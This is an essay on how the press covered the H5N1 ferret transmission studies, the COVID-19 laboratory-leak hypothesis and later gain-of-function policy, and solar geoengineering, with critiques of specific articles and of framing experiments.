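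Fouchier blamed the press for the misunderstanding. He later said that his original paper and his talk in Malta had both made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die. Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read that paper, disagreed: "What Ron is saying now is not what was in the paper." The original has never been public, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

The evidence against Fouchier is stronger on how easily the virus spread than on the ferret deaths. Three journalists independently reported the claim he made in Malta about its spread, and his institution repeated it. The evidence on the deaths is two news reports and Imperiale's memory of the paper. Still, Fouchier let the reports of dead ferrets stand for five months while he was giving interviews. Sandman thought Fouchier had exaggerated the danger to attract interest and then played it down to get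 the paper published, though Sandman acknowledged that he was inferring the motive.

### The reversal

By then a WHO meeting in Geneva, on 16 and 17 February, had opposed removing the details. Most of its 22 participants, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, were flu researchers. They had read the full and shortened papers. They concluded that experts could easily work out what was missing, and that nobody could quickly set up a secure way to share it with those who needed it. They also wanted the pause to continue until authorities had reviewed the safety rules.

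The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority thought that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, and that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term. New information had also persuaded them that the findings could help health workers monitor wild viruses.

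The six dissenters had read the same revised paper and thought Fouchier's virus appeared as dangerous as the wild strain. Reporters could not have settled the dispute by getting a copy, but they could have shown readers which results the two groups interpreted differently.

The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in its 22 June issue. The abstract of *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (2012) confirms that no ferret infected through the air died. Even so, one news story that month was headlined *Scientists Create Bird Flu That Spreads Easily Among Mammals*, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

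Zimmer's report in *The New York Times* on 25 June was better. A researcher told him that the odds of a wild virus making the remaining changes on its own might be one in a thousand or one in a million. That range is very wide, but readers could see from it how little anyone knew. Scientists did not publish numerical estimates of the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic until later.

### Who was to blame for the coverage

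No one appears to have published a content analysis of the H5N1 coverage, so the share of sensational stories is unknown. Leslie Gerwin of Princeton University complained in February 2012 that much of the coverage was "fixated on fear mongering", according to KFF Health News' *Bird Flu Controversy An Opportunity To Set A Higher Tone For Public Debate* (2012). Gerwin meant both the warnings about terrorists and the other side's warnings about censorship. A count would have been feasible, since *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* did something similar for the 2009 swine flu pandemic, using articles from twelve British newspapers.

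Racaniello had blamed scientists for the hype as early as December 2011. On his blog, virology.ws, he wrote that he could not fault reporters for lacking the background to interpret the studies, but that scientists should have known better than to call the virus dangerous. But he criticised Helen Branswell, a reporter he considered "usually restrained", for opening a story by saying that the virus could spread among ferrets "and perhaps in people". Branswell replied that she had written "perhaps" so that readers would not assume the virus could spread in people. Racaniello thought the point should have come later in the story, with a full explanation. Branswell's wording was accurate, but a second sentence saying that nobody had tested the virus in people would have answered his objection.

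Some of the best-informed outlets had a stake in the dispute. *Science* and *Nature* were covering papers they hoped to publish, *Scientific American* belonged to *Nature*'s publisher, and Osterholm's centre published CIDRAP News. *Scientific American* and CIDRAP News told their readers about these connections. All four outlets produced useful reporting, but a newspaper that relied on them for background got much of it from organisations close to the dispute.

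Reporters could not read the papers, but they could have asked Fouchier how many ferrets had caught the virus through the air and how many of those had died. If he had refused to answer, they could have printed his refusal next to his remark that the virus was one of the most dangerous anyone could make.

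## The laboratory-leak hypothesis and risky virology since 2020

The bird flu dispute was about what an altered virus might do if it escaped from a laboratory. When COVID-19 spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan in early 2020, some people suspected that the virus had escaped from one. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, including the closest then-known relative of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. For more than a year, much of the press wrongly treated the suspicion as disproved.

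Press coverage conflated three questions: whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, whether gain-of-function research was involved, and whether such research is too dangerous to do at all. Several proposed accounts of how the pandemic began differ on the first two questions.

| What might have happened | Laboratory origin? | Gain-of-function research? |
|---|---|---|
| An animal infected someone at a market or elsewhere | No | No |
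| A researcher caught an unaltered virus from a bat or a stored sample | Yes | No |
| A virus with new abilities escaped by accident | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody released a virus on purpose | Yes | Possibly |

If a reader puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 30 percent and thinks a leaked virus was as likely to be unaltered as altered, the chance that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic is 15 percent. Whether the research is too dangerous is a separate question. Critics of the bird flu experiments made their case eight years before the pandemic, and it would hold even if COVID-19 came from a market.

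### A headline ahead of the evidence

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, began publicly mentioning the Wuhan laboratory at the end of January 2020. Mediaite's *Washington Post Corrects 15-Month-Old Headline Falsely Calling Wuhan Lab Theory ‘Debunked’* quotes him as saying that "we don't have evidence that this disease originated there" but that "we need to at least ask the question". On 17 February *The Washington Post* reported his remarks. According to The Hill's *Washington Post issues correction on 2020 report on Tom Cotton, lab-leak theory*, the headline was "Tom Cotton keeps repeating a coronavirus conspiracy theory that was already debunked".

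Cotton answered on Twitter with what he called hypotheses, one in which the virus emerged naturally and three that involved the laboratory. DFRLab, a group that tracks disinformation, mentioned them in *U.S. Senator Tom Cotton amplified a coronavirus conspiracy denounced by scientists* (2020). But the line under its headline referred to a single "debunked claim", that the virus "may have been created in a Wuhan laboratory", even though a virus can escape from a laboratory without having been created there.

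Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist quoted by the *Post*, later told the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* that the story left out his statements in support of the leak hypothesis and "materially misrepresented my views". If his account is right, the *Post* called the idea debunked while quoting an expert who took it seriously.

Other *Post* journalists then repeated the label. In *Media Ignore Report on Wuhan Lab Cited for Hazardous Coronavirus Research*, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet hostile to the *Post*, quotes a news story of 5 March that described Cotton's idea as "debunked by scientists". In April, a *Post* newsletter again called it a "conspiracy theory", one day after the journalist Josh Rogin reported on State Department cables about the Wuhan laboratory.

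### The statement in The Lancet

Critics often blame the dismissal on a statement that 27 scientists published in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The statement came out two days after the first *Post* headline, so it cannot explain that headline, but it gave reporters something authoritative to cite. The signatories wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited published studies of the virus's genome, a letter from the heads of the US National Academies, and a draft paper that had gone online three days before, but they offered no new analysis.

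Some reporters handled this well. A news story that ChemDiv reposted as *Scientists ‘strongly condemn’ rumors and conspiracy theories about origin of coronavirus outbreak* pointed out that the signatories had not criticised any specific claim. It also distinguished between two ideas then circulating, that scientists had engineered the virus and that a laboratory worker had caught it while handling a bat.

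Medical News Today was less careful. It presented Cotton as an example of the people spreading such rumours, but described him only as accusing the Chinese authorities of secrecy. Thai PBS World announced that scientists had "debunked" theories that the virus "was engineered and originated in a Chinese laboratory", but the scientists had only condemned the theories and cited other people's work.

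The signatories had also declared "no competing interests". Peter Daszak, the zoologist who organised the statement, led the EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that had funded and worked with the Wuhan institute for years. If a leak had happened there, he might have shared the blame. Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) reports that the journal asked all 27 signatories to reconsider their declarations and in June 2021, sixteen months late, published a long declaration for Daszak. It disclosed that EcoHealth's work in China included making a small number of recombinant bat coronaviruses, which combine genetic material from different sources. It did not explicitly mention the Wuhan institute.

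Daszak had also chaired *The Lancet*'s task force on the origin of the pandemic, until he stepped aside that June, and belonged to the WHO team that visited Wuhan early in 2021. A reporter who cited the statement, the task force and the WHO team as three authorities would have been relying partly on the same man each time. Daszak knew bat viruses well, and his stake did not make him wrong, but readers needed to know about it. A reporter could have found out by asking whether any signatories had worked with the laboratory under suspicion.

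### What a genome could settle

The draft paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March 2020 as *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*. Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues (2020) compared the virus's genome with those of related viruses and concluded that SARS-CoV-2 "is not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus". They also wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

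The second claim covers much more than the first. Comparing genomes is a reasonable way to look for signs of engineering, but it is far less useful for detecting the escape of an unaltered virus, whose genome would be the same whether the first patient caught it at a market or from a laboratory sample. Kristian Andersen nevertheless told the press that his team could "firmly determine" that the virus arose through natural processes, and Lab Manager ran the story under the headline *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the paper, says in its *Visual timeline* that the paper was read about three million times within weeks.

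Readers did not know the paper's history. According to *Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review of how US health officials communicated, scientists told Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, about a possible laboratory origin at a meeting on 1 February 2020. He later gave uncredited editorial advice on the manuscript. The review faults officials for promoting one explanation without acknowledging that scientists had discussed another. That is a fair criticism of how they dealt with the public, wherever the virus came from, but it is not evidence of a leak. A Republican-led House subcommittee that examined the matter in 2024 found nothing linking Fauci to wrongdoing.

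By September 2020 the different hypotheses had merged so much that even a careful fact-check mixed them up. Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had left Hong Kong, told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus was "man-made" and that the Chinese government had released it intentionally. *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020), a fact-check for the American site PolitiFact, rated her claim "Pants on Fire", the site's lowest rating. Yan had weak evidence. Her paper had appeared on an open website, with backing from two organisations linked to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

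But the summary at the top of the fact-check told readers that health authorities had repeatedly said the virus "was not derived from a lab". In support, Funke quoted a WHO spokeswoman, who said that the virus had an animal origin and that nobody had constructed or manipulated it in a laboratory. Funke also quoted Fauci, who said the evidence leaned strongly against deliberate manipulation, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which said the virus probably came from an animal reservoir. A bat virus that infected a laboratory worker would fit all three statements. Funke wrote further down that the evidence did not exclude the accidental escape of a virus under study, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought that it did.

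### The letter in Science and the corrections

Eighteen scientists wrote in a letter to *Science* on 13 May 2021 that accidental release and natural spillover from animals "both remain viable" (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *Investigate the origins of COVID-19*). They objected to a joint WHO-China study, whose team had rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" without findings that clearly supported either explanation. Only 4 of the 313 pages in the study's report and annexes dealt with a possible accident. The Chinese half of the team had collected and summarised the data.

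The letter contained no new evidence about the virus, but it changed which scientists the public heard from. Many of the signatories had not spoken publicly before. Jesse Bloom, one of the organisers, told *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Gorman, 2021) that most of the discussion so far had come from a "relatively small number of people who feel very certain". Stanford Magazine (2021) credits the letter with prompting hundreds, if not thousands, of articles and a statement from the president.

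Television coverage changed at about the same time. GDELT Project's *How Has "Gain Of Function" Research Been Covered On Television News?* counted daily mentions of that phrase on CNN, MSNBC, Fox News and BBC News. The phrase barely appeared before late January 2021, and mentions rose sharply in mid-May, in short bursts. The letter may have caused the rise, but so may a heated exchange between Fauci and Senator Rand Paul about research in Wuhan, at a Senate hearing on 11 May. A count of one phrase cannot separate these possible causes, or show whether presenters explained the term or used it as an accusation. It does suggest that television viewers almost never heard this kind of research named in 2020, while newspapers were calling the leak debunked.

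PolitiFact withdrew its fact-check on 17 May. Its editors explained that their sources had included researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this assertion "is now more widely disputed". They now considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". At the end of the month the *Post* changed its headline about Cotton and added a correction saying the story had "inaccurately characterized" his comments. The editors had removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because, "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus".

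The *Post*'s correction is better than PolitiFact's because its editors accepted, with the words "then as now", that the headline was wrong on the day they printed it. PolitiFact's editors attributed their change to a shift in expert opinion, though their own article already contained the sentence that should have limited its summary. Neither outlet said that a leak had happened. Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (2021) reported in June that only a month earlier much of the press had derided the idea and Facebook had banned it as misinformation.

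### The case for a natural origin, and the overcorrection

The leak hypothesis had been dismissed without good reason, but that did not make it true. In July 2021, Snopes' *The ‘Occam’s Razor Argument’ Has Not Shifted* argued that the change in tone went further than the evidence justified. Some advocates of a leak had emphasized RaTG13, a bat virus whose genome is 96 percent identical to that of SARS-CoV-2. The remaining 4 percent amounts to about 1,200 differences in a genome of 30,000 letters. Snopes explained that the two viruses had evolved separately from a common ancestor for 20 to 50 years, so RaTG13 was not the direct ancestor of the pandemic virus.

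Later research strengthened the case for an animal origin. In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) argued from early genomes that the virus had jumped from animals to people more than once. Repeated jumps are easier to explain with infected animals on sale than with one laboratory accident. Four of the five scientists behind the *Nature Medicine* paper were also on this team, so the support was not wholly independent. But the team also included Michael Worobey, who had signed the letter in *Science*. A scientist who called both explanations viable and later helped make the case for one of them is particularly useful for a reporter to interview.

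Komesaroff and Dwyer (2023), in *The Question of the Origins of COVID-19 and the Ends of Science*, considered deliberate engineering clearly refuted and wrote that detailed investigations had failed to find any evidence of a leak. That failure would count for more if investigators had seen everything they needed. In *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* (Alwine, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023), five virologists and microbiologists said the debate continued mainly because some relevant data were not accessible.

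The scientists who wrote the 2020 paper have since softened their tone but kept their conclusion. In an article for the University of Sydney (2025), they wrote that the idea of a laboratory origin "is not, in itself, a conspiracy theory" and that they still considered it seriously, although no evidence for it had emerged. If they had put it that way in March 2020, headline writers would have had much less reason to call the matter closed.

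Official bodies still disagree about the origin of covid-19. WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the information it needed. In a 2023 summary of US intelligence, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. The CIA, previously undecided, came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025 with "low confidence", a term analysts use when their information is thin or fragmentary.

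The White House left out any such qualification when it titled its 2025 web page on the subject *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*. In July 2026 the conservative site PJ Media said in a news story that it was "almost certain" that scientists in Wuhan had "manufactured and leaked" the virus (Salgado (2026), *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*). Like the *Post* in 2020, PJ Media lumped the hypotheses together, but it did so to accept the most dramatic one rather than to reject them all.

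Much of the 2026 coverage was about Fauci. The Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* reported that a CIA whistleblower had accused him in May of misleading the intelligence agencies. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) covered the release of documents that, according to the director of national intelligence, showed he had similarly influenced the agencies' assessments. If the allegations are true, the agencies' older judgments deserve less trust, but that would not show where the virus came from.

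When PBS covered Fauci's appearance before a Senate committee in July, it told its audience that many scientists thought the virus had most likely jumped from animals, and that no new scientific information supported a leak. This was weight-of-evidence reporting. Another sentence, on the data China has withheld, would have explained why the question remains open.

### Is the research too dangerous?

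The pandemic also changed how reporters wrote about gain-of-function research. On 24 December 2024 the *Los Angeles Times* published an article by Susanne Rust and Karen Kaplan under a headline about fighting H5N1 bird flu "with one hand tied behind our backs". Researchers told them that government restrictions were making it harder to foresee how the virus, by then spreading in American cows, might start a human pandemic. The virologist Felicia Goodrum said "we're just flying in the dark" without gain-of-function experiments.

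The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson attacked the article in an essay for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research. He conceded that Rust and Kaplan had quoted both sides, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a bioethicist who asked what social value the studies had. But he complained that they had accepted their sources' scientific claims without checking them. The article dated the controversy to the COVID-19 pandemic, although the controversy began with the bird flu experiments of 2011. Arturo Casadevall told the reporters that those experiments had confirmed bird flu's potential to cause a human pandemic. Wain-Hobson replied that they had shown only that the virus could become able to spread through the air.

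He was right on both points. He also asked for a single piece of data to support another virologist's claim that the experiments had left the world better prepared, and the reporters should have asked for it too. His charge that the scientists were spreading "disinformation" is much weaker, since he offered no evidence that they disbelieved what they said. He urged journalists to stop asking Casadevall about flu, but Casadevall had argued for withholding details of the same experiments in the 2012 New York debate, so he did not automatically defend unrestricted research.

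In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling US agencies to stop or review "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy. *Science* soon reported that some specialists supported tighter rules but worried about the order. According to a summary of the article by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several thought its vague wording could curtail studies with little risk and large benefits. Lipsitch, who had long wanted more oversight, gave the order cautious support.

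This was a good choice of expert. Critics who oppose most regulation would probably have disliked any order, so readers learn more about this one from the objections of someone who supports regulation. In 2012 Sandman found that experts' views on bird flu fell into two fixed sets, and Lipsitch's views did not match either.

The new policy came out on 28 July 2026 and replaces rules from 2024, as ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms. It bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including some that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. Scientists may no longer use federal money to recreate extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function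 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date.

CIDRAP's reporter put "dangerous" in quotation marks, which was sensible because the word's scope was in dispute. She quoted the government's argument that some research is never worth the risk, and a warning from ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society, that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Her account of the disagreement was fair, but readers could not tell from it which experiments would stop.

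The Chinese news site Huxiu reported that September that the U.S. government had suspended 40 projects in 2025 and would keep them suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These figures help readers see that the policy reaches well beyond viruses that might cause a pandemic. Lipsitch said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

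Neergaard and Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the announcement came one day before a hearing for which Senator Paul had subpoenaed Fauci. The public therefore heard about the ban and the arguments over Wuhan together. Paul's central claim was that Fauci's institute had paid for the research that started the pandemic. Fauci denies this. HealthDay (2026) reported both positions and added that, according to NIH, the viruses studied with American money were different from the one that caused COVID-19.

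Paul also brought up Ron Fouchier's ferret experiments. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, quotes Paul citing "50% mortality for humans" alongside the mutations Fouchier's team had made. This pairs the wild virus's death rate with the altered virus, which had also misled readers in 2012. Gounder also found that the definition of gain-of-function research had changed six times in thirteen years, most recently in the week before the hearing. Two people can therefore agree about what was done in Wuhan and still give opposite answers about whether the United States paid for gain-of-function research there. A reporter can avoid much of the confusion by describing the experiment and saying which definition each speaker is using.

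## Solar geoengineering in the news

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The planet would go on warming if governments decided against it, whereas an altered bird flu virus cannot escape from a laboratory if virologists never make one. In the best-known version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would release tiny particles high in the atmosphere, where they would act like the haze from a large volcanic eruption. In another, marine cloud brightening, machines would spray sea salt into clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more light. These methods might change rainfall or cause crops to fail, and they would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. If governments relied on the particles for decades and then suddenly stopped, the warming the particles had held back would return quickly, which researchers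 call termination shock. But the cooling might also prevent some floods, droughts and storms. A reporter therefore has to describe both the harm the technique might do and the warming it might reduce.

White (2025), in *The non-scientist's guide to reporting on climate repair*, a Reuters Institute paper, recalls that the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the planet and caused widespread famine. For decades, sulphur pollution from ships had a gentler cooling effect by creating clouds that reflected sunlight. New fuel rules cut that pollution in 2020, and the scientist Tianle Yuan estimated that this may have as much as doubled the rate of warming during the 2020s. Readers will get a very different impression of solar geoengineering from a story that mentions only the volcano than from one that mentions only the ships.

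### Who speaks, and about what

Newspapers began to take notice of solar geoengineering in 2006, after the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about putting sulphur particles in the stratosphere. For *Framing geoengineering in the media* (2010), Holly Buck, then at Lund University in Sweden, collected 93 newspaper articles from 1990 to 2010. Nearly all were from 2006 or later, and they covered carbon removal as well as sunlight reflection. To find out whom the newspapers were quoting, she identified who had made each of about 500 statements in the news stories.

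Natural scientists and engineers made 70 percent of the statements. Two of them, David Keith and Ken Caldeira, accounted for 15 percent. Government officials and political scientists made 14 percent and economists 7 percent. Women made only 15 statements, or 3 percent, all of them sceptical or hostile. That is too few to show what women in the field thought. The shares may well have changed since 2010.

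The social scientist Sikina Jinnah told White that "risk tolerance is a social choice." Physicists and atmospheric chemists are the right people to ask how particles scatter light, but they have no special authority on how much danger the rest of the world should accept in exchange for cooling.

Buck also looked at frames, meaning the kind of problem a story presents. The most common was catastrophe, with 60 percent of the newspaper articles describing a planet in urgent need of saving. Only 7.5 percent made a real attempt to explain the science, compared with 18 percent of 85 online items that were popular on Digg, a site where users voted for articles.

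The mix of topics changed quickly. In a sample of 181 articles from leading English-language newspapers, nearly all from 2006 to 2011, none of the 2006 articles discussed who would govern solar geoengineering. By 2011, 43 percent did, and fewer presented it as a quick technical fix. Over the whole period, 71 percent weighed risks against benefits in some way.

Coverage that mentions both can still give an unfair impression. Matuschka's *Climate Plumbing* examined 68 articles published up to May 2014 by four large German outlets: *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the tabloid *Bild*. Natural scientists, especially physicists, again dominated the coverage. Matuschka thought the journalists often undercut these scientists by surrounding their remarks with derogatory language, which made calls for more research sound like hubris. The articles also emphasised the risks of geoengineering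 more than those of continued warming.

Matuschka's study was small, and the only outside check on his categories came from one ordinary news reader. In one place he describes the experts as mostly optimistic about technology, and in another as mostly hesitant. If they were optimistic, some of the journalists' scepticism may have been useful. But he did identify that a reporter can quote every scientist accurately and still distort what they meant, which counting quotations would not reveal.

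Burnard and Colvin's *Storylines of Geoengineering in the Australian Media* found four main storylines in online coverage from 2006 to 2018, including geoengineering as a "Faustian bargain" and as "plan B". Burnard and Colvin worried that talk of geoengineering could become an excuse for delaying emissions cuts. They also thought the coverage gave the public a basis for critical debate, because it discussed risks and distinguished sunlight reflection from carbon removal.

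The most detailed figures for the United States come from Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*. They coded 71 news articles from 2014 to 2022, recording whether each of ten frames appeared anywhere in the text. Risk appeared in 87 percent of the articles, usually as unknown or uncontrolled danger. Slightly more than half discussed environmental effects, and a similar share discussed whether the technique was natural. About 40 percent raised the worry that solar geoengineering would weaken motivation to address the causes of climate change, and about a third mentioned governance or national security.

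The 87 percent figure is not evidence of sensationalism, because the researchers recorded only whether an article mentioned a risk. Nobody has tried aerosol injection on a large scale, so a good article would mention the unknown risks. To judge whether the articles exaggerated, the researchers would have had to compare what each one said about a risk with the evidence for it.

### What a frightening story does to support

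Toby Bolsen and Risa Palm, who worked on that count, also tested how such stories affect readers. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2022) reports a July 2021 experiment in which 1,075 Americans each read one of eight short texts, assigned at random. Among those who read only a neutral definition, average support for research was 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4.

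Other groups read the definition and an argument for or against the technique. The argument for it was that it offered a fast and fairly cheap way to gain time. The argument against it was that it could change rainfall, threaten wildlife, cause droughts and famines, and harm the ozone layer. In October 2022, Bolsen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,005 people and questioned them again five days later. The researchers added a more emotive version of the risks, which alluded to Hansel and Gretel and used phrases such as "rogue actors" and "hack the planet".

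The table shows how far each text moved support for research from the neutral group's level. The 2021 scores also reflect whether people expected the research to have good or bad consequences.

| What people read | 2021, straight away | 2022, straight away | 2022, five days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.15 (could be chance) | +0.22 | +0.20 (could be chance) |
| Risks | −0.85 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
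| Risks in emotive language | Not tested | −0.93 | −0.31 |
| Benefits, then risks | −0.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Risks, then the value of scientific research | −0.36 | Not tested | Not tested |

The warnings moved people much more than the promises did. In 2021 the unfavourable text lowered average support from 4.42 to 3.57, from slightly in favour to slightly against. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Because 102 people had rated the two texts about equally persuasive beforehand, Bolsen and colleagues expected them to cancel out when shown together, but support fell by 0.60.

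Two details of the design make that result harder to interpret. The combined text always gave the benefits before the risks, and readers may have been influenced most by what they read last. The separate texts also had different headlines, with the favourable one crediting the recommendation to "top American scientists" and the unfavourable one calling it a "controversial report". The word "controversial" may therefore have caused some of the drop from the unfavourable text, rather than the droughts and famines it described.

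Most of the effects in the second experiment faded quickly. The paper's summary calls the impact "durable", but its conclusion says the effects "appear to be ephemeral and decay rapidly", and the figures support the conclusion. After five days only the emotive version still lowered support for research, and its effect was a third of its original size. Even that result is weak, because the researchers tested for a change in one direction only, and a test for change in either direction would have narrowly missed the usual cutoff. Some people who had read the emotive version also learned on the fifth day that leading scientists recommended research, and their support was almost level with the neutral group's.

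These experiments show little about ordinary news reading. Participants could not skip the article or choose another one, as news readers can, and the second experiment excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Most Americans know almost nothing about solar geoengineering, so the text was probably the first argument about it that many participants had seen. Each text also combined several arguments, so the experiments cannot show which ones mattered. News readers may see the same warning many times, but a single exposure followed by a five-day wait cannot show whether the effects of repeated warnings accumulate.

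The experiments also measured readers' support rather than their understanding, and a reader whose support drops after learning of a real danger may simply be better informed. They found that a paragraph of benefits may not balance a frightening story in readers' minds, which gives reporters a reason to state each risk precisely, but not to leave any out.

### Errors that keep recurring

White asked scientists, non-profit organisations and entrepreneurs what the press gets wrong. They complained most often that reporters confuse carbon removal with carbon capture. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, while carbon capture stops a power station or factory from releasing it. In 2024 the BBC asked in a headline whether carbon capture was an effective way to tackle carbon dioxide, but the story was about a plant that removes it from the air.

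Sunlight reflection does neither, yet "geoengineering" has long covered both reflection and removal. A reader who sees the word without an explanation cannot tell which dangers apply. Termination shock, for example, is a danger of reflection. Rob Bellamy, a social scientist at the University of Manchester, advises reporters to name each method separately. He has stopped using "geoengineering" because he thinks it makes the methods sound bad.

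Accurate descriptions can also tilt a story. One version describes stratospheric aerosol injection as "spraying sulphuric acid into the upper atmosphere", and another as "mimicking the effects of a volcanic eruption". Bellamy believes that calling something natural or unnatural has arguably the biggest effect on how people see it, but the evidence on sunlight reflection is less clear. Bolsen and colleagues cite a British survey in which people were more supportive when they read a comparison with natural processes such as volcanoes, and an American experiment in which such wording made no difference. A reporter can give both the comparison and its limits by saying that large eruptions cool the planet and that Tambora's caused a famine.

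Claudia Wieners, a researcher who supports carefully regulated studies, told White that stories tend to present the technique either as a wonderful invention or as "the way to hell". Whitney Peterson, who works for a non-profit promoting public discussion of solar geoengineering, was tired of headlines asking whether this is a bad idea whose time has come. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), a feature in *BBC Science Focus*, continues this habit by calling the idea "bizarre" and "once-shunned" in the rest of its headline. The article starts more helpfully, saying that cutting emissions is the undisputed solution and that geoengineering would be a temporary addition.

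As a remedy, White's sources recommend comparing the risks of acting with the risks of not acting. The climate scientist David Ho gave the example of a hundred whales dying if people do nothing and two dying if they do something. This explains the principle well, but it assumes that somebody knows both numbers. Nobody can say with confidence how much harm aerosol injection would do, or whether it would harm the same people that warming would have harmed. For example, the countries that lost rainfall might not be those that escaped the worst heat.

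How good solar geoengineering looks also depends on what it is compared with. Peterson (2024), in *Bridging the Science Communications Gap*, urges reporters to compare it with unmitigated climate change, which can make almost anything look attractive. She also passes on much fairer advice from the US National Academies, which is to make the comparison for several levels of emissions and several possible responses. A reporter could compare a world that cuts emissions quickly with one that cuts them slowly, and then ask what reflecting sunlight would add to each.

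Many of White's sources work on these technologies or want research to continue, so their complaints about hostile coverage are unsurprising. White also documents the opposite fault in coverage of Running Tide, a company that planned to sink seaweed in the ocean to store carbon. Its coverage was glowing for years, and she found only one sceptical story from before June 2024. That month, the company announced its closure on the same day that the Icelandic outlet *Heimildin* published an investigation. Ho blamed uncritical reporting, but he also pointed out that independent experts are scarce. He was himself chief science officer of a start-up that shared some of Running Tide's funders.

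### The test in Alameda

On 2 April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed tiny particles of sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to test whether their machine could produce particles of the right size and to see how these moved through the air. They were not trying to brighten clouds that day. The organisers had not widely announced the test, because they feared a public backlash, and they gave *The New York Times* exclusive access to the first spraying.

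City officials said they learned of the experiment from the newspaper. In May they told the researchers to stop while the city looked into safety. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk to people nearby, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume.

The organisers had a reasonable motive for limiting access, since a crowd of reporters might have made a small equipment test look like the start of an attempt to control the weather. But doing so also made the secrecy part of the story. Other outlets could not watch the spraying, and residents read about it only after it had begun. A reporter with exclusive access could ask whether anyone had told the city, the most important local question, without understanding cloud physics.

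A dispute in St Ives, Cornwall, went much the same way, although it concerned carbon removal. Planetary Technologies, a Canadian company, planned to add magnesium hydroxide to the bay so that the sea would absorb more carbon dioxide. It held public meetings and published its methods, but residents then discovered that it had already run one test without their knowledge. News stories alternated between local worries and company reassurances, and White could not find a journalist who had asked an outside expert to review the published methods. An independent review later judged the project "very low risk". Opposition continued, and the company cancelled the project in April 2025.

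In both places, the reassuring safety findings came after residents had become suspicious. Earlier publicity might not have persuaded them, since they might have just objected sooner. But a newspaper can commission its own expert check before a dispute starts, when readers are more likely to listen to the findings.

### Companies, bans and chemtrails

Start-ups as well as university researchers now work on solar geoengineering. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico. In response, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. *Solar geoengineering for profit*, a page by campaigners against the technology, cites an October 2025 *Politico* report that another start-up, Stardust Solutions, would receive $60 million from Lowercarbon Capital and other investors.

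Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. In November 2026, Heatmap News reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

Money and private meetings are legitimate subjects for reporters. The usual questions are who is paying, what they expect in return, and whether anyone outside the company can check its claims. Peterson told White that she wanted the press to find out more about the funders and their motives. These questions matter more for a company than for a university laboratory, because a company may not publish its results for other scientists to check.

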